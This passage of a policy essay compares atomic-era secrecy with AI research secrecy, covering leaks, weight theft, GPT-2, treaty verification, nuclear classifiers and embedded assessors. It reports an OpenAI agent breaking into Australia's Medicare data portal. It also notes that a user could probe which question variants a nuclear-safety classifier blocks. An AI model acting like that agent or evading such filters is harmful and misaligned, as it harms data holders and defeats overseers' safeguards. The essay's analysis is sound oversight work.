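and a leak removes only *I*. Suppose that *I* is 12 months in both cases. For the bomb, *B* was about 48 months, so a leak would cut the lag from 60 months to 48, or by a fifth. For an AI company that already has its chips, *B* might be three months. The same leak would then cut the lag from 15 months to three, or by four fifths.

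A company with a large data centre can usually switch it to a new training method, whereas a plant for separating uranium could not start making plutonium. This makes leaks to well-equipped rivals more damaging in AI than they were in the nuclear case. A country or group without enough chips is closer to the Soviet position in 1945 and gains much less from a leak. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) treat controls on specialized chips as one of the main ways governments could restrict dangerous AI. Training the most advanced models now takes many thousands of these chips, though Barnett and Scher warn that this could change.

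Leaked information can also weaken controls on physical materials. The United States and Britain tried to buy up the world's supply of high-quality uranium ore. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, the poorer ore left to the Soviet Union would have made a uranium-235 bomb slow and expensive to build, but it was good enough for producing plutonium. Spies supplied the design of a plutonium bomb, so the shortage of good ore mattered less. According to AsiaOne, distillation might similarly weaken American restrictions on chip exports, because it lets a developer get more ability out of the chips it has. The comparison is limited, because distillation passes on only selected skills, while the spies supplied the design of a complete bomb.

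### Files that anyone can copy

A stolen bomb design was still only a design. The spy Alan Nunn May managed to give the Soviet Union 162 micrograms of uranium-235, which is about one seventy-millionth of what the MAUD Committee thought a bomb would need. A trained AI model is a file, and a copy works as well as the original. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Over a connection that carries a billion bits a second, copying it would take

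(2 × 10^12 × 8) ÷ 10^9 = 16,000 seconds,

or about four and a half hours. In the formula above, theft of the file removes both *I* and *B*. The thief still needs chips to run the model for many users, and the file does not show how to build the next one. But this is the most damaging kind of leak, and it has no real nuclear counterpart. The nearest would have been the theft of a finished bomb that the thief could then duplicate. Barnett and Scher list the protection of model parameters and of secret algorithms as separate research problems, which makes sense because a rival can use either without the other.

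Releasing an open-weight model has the same effect without any theft, and nobody can take the copies back. A company that regrets selling access can close accounts, but it can't recover the answers customers have already saved. Copying also helps defenders. For example, one corrected version of PHP could protect millions of servers.

### Checking a leak, and what a leak leaves out

AI rivals can also check leaked information more easily than Stalin's scientists could. Beria suspected a trap, so it mattered that two different spies supplied the plutonium design. An AI researcher who hears of a new training method can often try it on a small model within days. A small test may miss a method that only works at a large scale, but a false lead usually wastes little time. Easier checking makes leaks more useful to rivals and makes planting false information a weaker defence than it was against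 the Soviet Union.

Leaks are less damaging when the work also depends on skill that nobody has written down. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* gives the example of research taste, the trained sense of which problems and approaches are worth pursuing, which is hard to steal by photographing documents. A follower who learns one idea may therefore catch up on that idea but still choose worse experiments afterwards. Unlike the Soviet Union, however, companies can legally acquire the skill by hiring the people who have it.

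Some knowledge of a rival's progress may even reduce the danger. Barnett and Scher consider a world where countries hold back their AI projects because each threatens to sabotage any rival that gets too far ahead. This could work only if security were weak enough for governments to see one another's progress, yet strong enough to keep the models from terrorists and other private groups. They doubt the arrangement would be stable. A government that learned of a rival's progress might also respond as Stalin did after Hiroshima, by speeding up its own project.

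## Withholding AI research: choice, review, law and costs

Most secrecy in AI so far has come from companies not publishing their results. Some researchers want outsiders to review papers before publication, as Breit's committee did in 1940, or want a secrecy law modelled on the Atomic Energy Act.

### GPT-2 and MIRI's private research

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a passage of text in fairly convincing prose. The company published a paper on its method but released only a small version of the trained model. It feared that people would use the full 1.5-billion-parameter version to write fake news and spam or to impersonate others. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model on 5 November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

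OpenAI had withheld the full model, the training code and the training text, but it had revealed that such a model was possible and roughly how to make one, so others with enough computing power could build their own. In August two recent graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released a copy of the full model. They had recreated the text collection themselves and trained the copy with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. The delay lasted about six months, and researchers used some of that time to study how well people and software could recognize generated text. It is hard to say whether the delay prevented any harm, since the lack of misuse could mean that caution worked or that the model was never very dangerous. The second explanation seems more likely, because GPT-2's text tended to become incoherent within a page or so.

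The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the non-profit that had published Grace's study of Szilard, tried a much stricter policy. In November 2018 its director, Nate Soares, announced that most new results would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them. Publication now had to be justified, rather than secrecy, much as the Atomic Energy Act had required for nuclear data. Soares's reason, which Szilard had not used, was that MIRI's researchers worried that ideas for understanding AI might also make it more powerful, and some shied away from such ideas until they had considered the consequences. With results private by default, they could think first and decide about publication later.

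Two years later Soares wrote that this research had largely failed, and MIRI has since moved mostly into policy and public communication. There is no evidence that secrecy caused the failure. But because most of the work stayed private, other researchers can't tell which approaches MIRI tried and may spend years repeating them. They also can't judge whether any of the work would have been dangerous to publish.

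### What companies withheld in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 large companies had a commercial reason to publish less. In April of that year, the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and that its researchers often had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish at all. Joliot would have lost credit and perhaps funding by staying silent in 1939, whereas an AI company may gain by keeping a useful method to itself. Individual researchers still lose publications, but companies pay them well, which is roughly the compensation Szilard proposed to Briggs for young physicists. The drawback is that a company with this motive will withhold research because it is valuable, whether or not it is dangerous.

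The danger was clearer in a late 2026 case involving encryption. Much of the encryption on the internet depends on mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. RSA, a widely used system, relies on the difficulty of finding two large prime numbers from their product alone. Anyone who found a fast way to do this could read protected messages and forge digital signatures.

Kovacs (2026) reported on 9 November, in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, that DeepMind's agents, working with cryptographers, had found more efficient ways to forge signatures and factor keys. Both methods apply to 1,024-bit keys, while keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. Naming the weak system did relatively little harm, because standards bodies had told users to abandon 1,024-bit keys more than ten years earlier.

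Anthropic and OpenAI were more guarded about discoveries that affected systems still in common use. In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, the companies said that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They were also strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

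The arrangement resembles that of 1940, when Admiral Bowen told the uranium scientists to impose whatever censorship they thought necessary. However, the companies were hiding their methods only to give people time to replace the weak systems. The replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography, use different mathematics and are designed to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), signed by eight companies including Apple, Google and Microsoft, supported a faster move to the new standards. Szilard never got that many rivals to agree, though signing the statement only required the companies to endorse government advice, not to withhold results.

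*OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the two companies aim to convert their own systems by mid-2027. They conceded that laboratories outside America also do research, and since two American laboratories had found weaknesses separately, a third laboratory may well do so. The secret therefore has to last only until most users have switched. It will still have some value after that, because a spy may have recorded encrypted messages years ago and be waiting for a way to read them.

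### Review before publication

While the rumours about encryption spread, cryptographers set up a body that looks rather like Breit's committee, made up of specialists with no legal power. *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) describes the Cryptography Incident Review Group as a way to assess advances in code-breaking. According to CircleID's *Cryptographers Form Group to Advise on Disclosure of Cryptographic Breaks*, its 21 members will advise on responsible disclosure and on communication with the people affected. But journal editors would hold a paper back at Breit's request, whereas the cryptographers can only advise companies that choose to listen, and those companies can announce a discovery without a journal.

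*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), written by MIRI staff, makes a far more ambitious proposal. Under its draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The treaty would limit the size of training runs and restrict research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. For example, it would restrict research on methods for training a model across many scattered sites, because inspectors would be looking for large concentrations of chips.

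The draft uses "restricted research" for everything the treaty would touch. Inspectors would monitor the part it calls controlled, and nobody would be allowed to do the part it calls banned. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, applies "restricted" to the banned part alone and lists 28 ways to enforce the ban. Two of them concern plans and papers:

- Under pre-registration, organizations working close to the banned area would submit their research plans before they start.
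- Under pre-publication review, they would submit their results before publishing. Reviewers, perhaps helped by automated classifiers, would check that the work was not banned.

Scher leaves open where the boundary of banned research should lie. Setting that boundary is the hardest part of the scheme, and he acknowledges that predicting what research will lead to is inherently difficult. McMillan and Abelson published their letter on neptunium because they had not seen how it related to fission. A reviewer could also have approved the mathematics method that DeepSeek later used for R1.

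Reviewing papers also cannot stop a company from using a discovery it never intended to publish. Breit wanted to keep American results from Germany while American physicists went on using them, but the treaty is meant to stop the work itself. Scher therefore expects more from whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and automated checks of code and computer use.

Small projects would be the hardest to catch. The draft treaty would prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 advanced AI chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. But Scher cites a finding that developers had needed fewer than eight such chips for about half of the new methods used in two leading models, so they could have worked out those methods on equipment the treaty would leave unmonitored. They would still have needed a large data centre to train a leading model, and inspectors could look there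 for undeclared methods.

Making the research a crime would deter many people even without inspections. Scher informally guesses that total effort would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level. If progress were proportional to effort, what now takes a year would take between 10 and 100 years. He calls the figure speculative, and it also depends on humans doing most of the work, because a prison sentence does not deter a copy of an AI model running on a hidden computer.

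### Could a model be born secret?

The US Atomic Energy Act may already cover some AI models. Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI “Born Secret”?* that a model which gives a user instructions for a nuclear weapon may well be communicating Restricted Data under the Act. This would hold even if the model had assembled the answer from public sources, as Morland did. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop the release, and officials could subpoena the developer to examine what the model produces.

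A company that keeps a model on its own servers can filter the answers, so perhaps only the answers would be born secret. Filtering is extremely difficult with an open-weight model, and Zhang and Henderson suggest that the parameters might be secret from the moment training put the information into them. In that case, anyone who published the parameters would have permanently released Restricted Data.

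The developer would also need "reason to believe" that the data would be used to injure the United States. Zhang and Henderson point out that Warren treated this as settled once he had found Morland's article dangerous. They add that AI companies have published warnings about the nuclear risks of their own models, and that a prosecutor could quote these warnings. If they are right, a company that warns the public faces more legal risk than one that says nothing.

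The argument has several weak points. Warren's ruling binds no other court. The 1998 rule that a senior official must personally classify private work is hard to reconcile with the idea that a file can become secret during training without anyone noticing. Somebody also has to decide whether a model's answer is correct. A model might produce ten designs of which one would work, and neither the user nor the company could tell which.

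Zhang and Henderson want the government to set clear thresholds and a process for testing models, especially for small developers without contacts in Washington. They also think that the federal Act may override state laws on nuclear risks from AI, such as a bill that California's legislature passed in 2024 but the governor vetoed. Finally, they doubt that restricting information is the right tool. If ordinary people can get a weapon design from a model, it may be better to concentrate on later steps in making a weapon, which for nuclear weapons would mainly mean controlling the material.

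### A filter for nuclear questions

A company that wants to test for this danger faces an awkward problem. Its staff lack the knowledge to recognize a correct answer, and if they did obtain one, they might have created Restricted Data on an ordinary office computer. Anthropic dealt with this by working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that looks after American nuclear weapons. In August 2025 it described how they had built a classifier, a program that reads a conversation and judges whether it is dangerous:

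1. NNSA specialists spent about a year testing Claude models in a secure setting.
2. They drew up a list of signs that distinguish worrying questions from harmless ones about, say, nuclear power or medicine. They wrote it so that Anthropic's staff were allowed to read it.
3. Anthropic built the classifier from the list and tried it on several hundred artificial conversations.
4. The NNSA compared the results with its own judgements.

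The classifier flagged about 95 per cent of the dangerous conversations and none of the harmless ones. Anthropic then began using it on real conversations with Claude.

Those are good results, but a test on a few hundred conversations cannot show how often the classifier will be wrong among millions. Suppose one conversation in a million is a real attempt to get weapons information, and the classifier wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 10,000. Among 100 million conversations, it would flag 95 of the 100 real attempts and about 10,000 harmless ones. Fewer than one in a hundred flagged conversations would be a real attempt, and someone would still have to review the others.

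The list of signs is a small official release of the kind Smyth and Tolman negotiated. Anthropic had to learn from it what mattered without learning why. A patient user could vary a question and learn something by seeing which versions the filter blocks, the same weakness Hansen used in his design contest. A company can limit this by closing suspicious accounts and blocking a much wider area than the actual secrets.

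### What the First Amendment allows

A law against publishing dangerous AI research would face the objections that *The Progressive* raised, with less history to support it than nuclear secrecy had. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) distinguish two policies that courts would probably treat differently. Under licensing, a company would need official approval before training or releasing a model. Under classification, the government would declare certain research secret, even if private researchers had done it.

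Licensing has the better chance in court. Mark and Scher think that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights, the trained parameters. Even if it protects both, they expect courts to accept a licence requirement with enough procedural safeguards. The Supreme Court set out such safeguards in a 1965 film censorship case, in which it required a quick decision and prompt review by a judge, and put the burden of proof on the censor.

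The slowness of regulation may be a bigger obstacle than free-speech protections. Mark and Scher argue that Congress would have to pass a new law to give an agency the power, and that ordinary rule-making may be too slow for AI. In late 2026, followers were only months behind the best closed models, so an agency that took a year to make a rule might be regulating models that others had already matched.

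Classifying research would be much harder to defend. Courts would see it as a classic prior restraint, so the government would have to show that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm. Publishing a better training method would rarely meet that test, because someone would still have to get the chips, train a model and misuse it. In the Progressive case, Judge Warren granted an injunction on weaker grounds, but nobody disputed what a hydrogen bomb could do. A judge in an AI case would first have to be persuaded that the danger was real.

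The closest precedent concerns software. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption method called Snuffle, as a paper and as a program, but export rules required a government licence. A district court agreed with him that the program was speech. Mark and Scher stress that the case is not binding and that the question remains open. Courts have since tended to consider how much a program communicates ideas and how much it simply performs a function. By that standard, a research paper is clearly protected, while a file of a trillion numbers that nobody can read probably isn't.

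### The Medicare breach

Few legal rules cover the failures that companies would rather not discuss. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government did not learn of it until September. *Information Age* reported in November that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

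A delay of this kind has two parts, the time *d* before the company notices the breach and the time *r* it then waits before telling anyone. The dates of the breach and the notice give only the sum, about 90 days. Suppose a law had required the company to report within three days of discovery. If *d* was 80 days and *r* was 10, the law would have cut the delay to 83 days. If *d* was 10 and *r* was 80, the delay would have fallen to 13. Better monitoring would shorten the delay much more in the first case than in the second.

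In the nuclear programmes, some delays in disclosure came from ignorance and others from concealment. Nobody in the Oak Ridge plant had noticed that the uranium solution was dangerous, so nobody reported it. The officials who classified the plutonium injections knew what had happened and chose to hide it. People tend to suspect concealment whenever they learn of a problem late, and a company that was merely careless can clear itself only by publishing the date it found out.

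There can be good reasons to delay telling the public, such as a security hole that is still open, but the system's owner needs to know about the hole in order to close it. In the cryptography case, Anthropic and OpenAI say they reported promptly to the US government and delayed telling the public. That may well be true, but outsiders cannot check because the companies are withholding the exact dates. They are presumably doing so for security, since a date would help a rival estimate how capable a model must be to find the weaknesses.

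### Assessors inside the companies

One answer is to give outsiders access and let them publish what they find. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had received access much like that of employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. It cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and narrower publication rights.

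OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers four organizations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

A right to redact is reasonable, since an assessor might otherwise publish a method that a competitor could copy. But only the company and the assessor can judge whether a deletion protects a real secret or hides something embarrassing. In 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission said publicly that it classified documents only for national security, but it was also withholding them to avoid lawsuits. Assessors could guard against such misuse by stating how many passages the company removed and whether they thought each removal was justified, without repeating the content. A company could also agree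 to a fixed limit on delays, because a report on a model's risks loses much of its value once a newer model has replaced the one it describes.

The assessors also work only with the AI company's consent, and a company that dislikes a report can presumably decline to renew the agreement. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and a plant's owner cannot end that arrangement. Scher cites it as a precedent for placing auditors in AI companies.

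### Secrecy and deliberation

Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, as summarized by Hatz, think that secrecy can also severely damage deliberation inside an organization and undermine the trust that cooperation requires. They studied the failed American plan of 1946 to place atomic energy under international control, and they list excessive secrecy among the causes of its failure, alongside the growing conflict with the Soviet Union, worries about sovereignty, and domestic politics.

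The harm to deliberation comes from having few readers. Suppose that a plan has a serious flaw, that each reader has a 20 per cent chance of noticing it, and that each also has a 1 per cent chance of leaking the plan. With five readers, the chance that somebody sees the flaw is

1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67 per cent,

and the chance of a leak is about 5 per cent. With 20 readers the chances are about 99 and 18 per cent. Whether to add the other 15 depends on how much worse a leak would be than the flaw. A security officer who answers only for leaks will always prefer five.

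The argument probably applies more strongly to AI companies' decisions than to their technical secrets. A company can keep a training method within a small team and still let many people discuss whether to release the model. The Manhattan Project did not separate discussion of the bomb's use from its technical details, so only scientists who already knew how the bomb worked could question its use.

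Damage to trust is harder to avoid. Two companies that hide their methods can still compare safety rules, but neither can be sure that the other isn't secretly ahead. If one discloses enough to reassure the other, it may also give away any lead it has. Scher's verification proposals are meant to avoid this problem, for instance through automated code review that reports only whether a program breaks the rules.

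### What a warning gives away

Someone inside an AI company who knows of a danger may want to warn people without helping anyone to cause it, but even a vague warning can start others guessing. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) traces the rumours about encryption to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who wrote in late November that he was "virtually certain" that Anthropic and OpenAI had important results on code-breaking. He cited several reliable sources but gave no details, so readers guessed at them, and the story became one about factoring.

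Tangermann (2026) reports in *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* that an Anthropic engineer then shared a link to a page on the review group's website announcing a forthcoming statement. This set off more speculation, although the page contained nothing about any discovery. By 30 November, Tangermann adds, the German cybersecurity agency was examining claims that someone had broken RSA with 2,048-bit keys.

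Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that on 2 December three US bodies confirmed that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in current use, but said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) write in *The world is not ending* that the apparently mixed messages left even security experts struggling to judge the danger. Cryptocurrencies fell sharply. Rivals had learned from a vague warning that there was something to find, while the public had been given no guidance on what to do about it.

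The table sorts some of these statements, together with four invented ones, by the level of knowledge they give away.

| Statement | Level | What a rival learns |
|---|---|---|
| AI may one day break common encryption (invented) | None | Nothing new |
| Our company took weeks to notice what an agent had done (invented) | None about the technology | That the company's monitoring is weak |
| Aaronson's remark | Existence, second-hand | That a search may be worthwhile |
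| A British official's statement to the *Financial Times* that the discovery is new and "valid" | Existence, confirmed | That a search can succeed |
| The joint statement of 5 December | Existence and a little of the route | That AI models found weaknesses in the mathematics, and that post-quantum standards are not affected |
| The weakness lies in a particular step of a named system (invented) | Route | Where to look |
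| The working program (invented) | Detail | How to carry out the attack |

Whether a warning reveals that something is feasible depends mainly on what the speaker would have said if it were not. Employees of AI companies warn about encryption in general terms whether or not anyone has found a weakness, so a foreign laboratory learns very little from such a warning. An official who has seen the evidence would rarely confirm a false discovery, so a confirmation, such as officials' sworn statements that Morland was right, removes most of the doubt.

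A warning therefore reveals that something can be done if the listener doubted it, the speaker is in a position to know, and the warning would make no sense unless somebody had succeeded. This does damage if the listener can also act on it, as a laboratory with the necessary computers could by starting to search the same day.

Disclosure is sometimes unavoidable because people need the information to protect themselves. Before Hiroshima, the American government could keep the bomb secret without leaving its citizens exposed to a known fault that they needed to repair. People who use weak encryption have to replace it, and they cannot do so unless someone tells them which systems are safe. The reassurance about post-quantum standards gave attackers a hint about where not to look for weaknesses, but without it the advice to switch would have been useless.

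An insider often has more choice, because many warnings concern a company's conduct and can leave out what its models can do. The public can judge a team for skipping a safety test, or for telling a government three months late, without learning any method. If insiders can't explain the danger without describing the capability, they can report it to someone who is bound to keep it confidential. Scher proposes secure channels for whistleblowers, with rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects. Assessors who already work inside a company could also receive these reports, provided that the company has no right to redact what its employees tell them.
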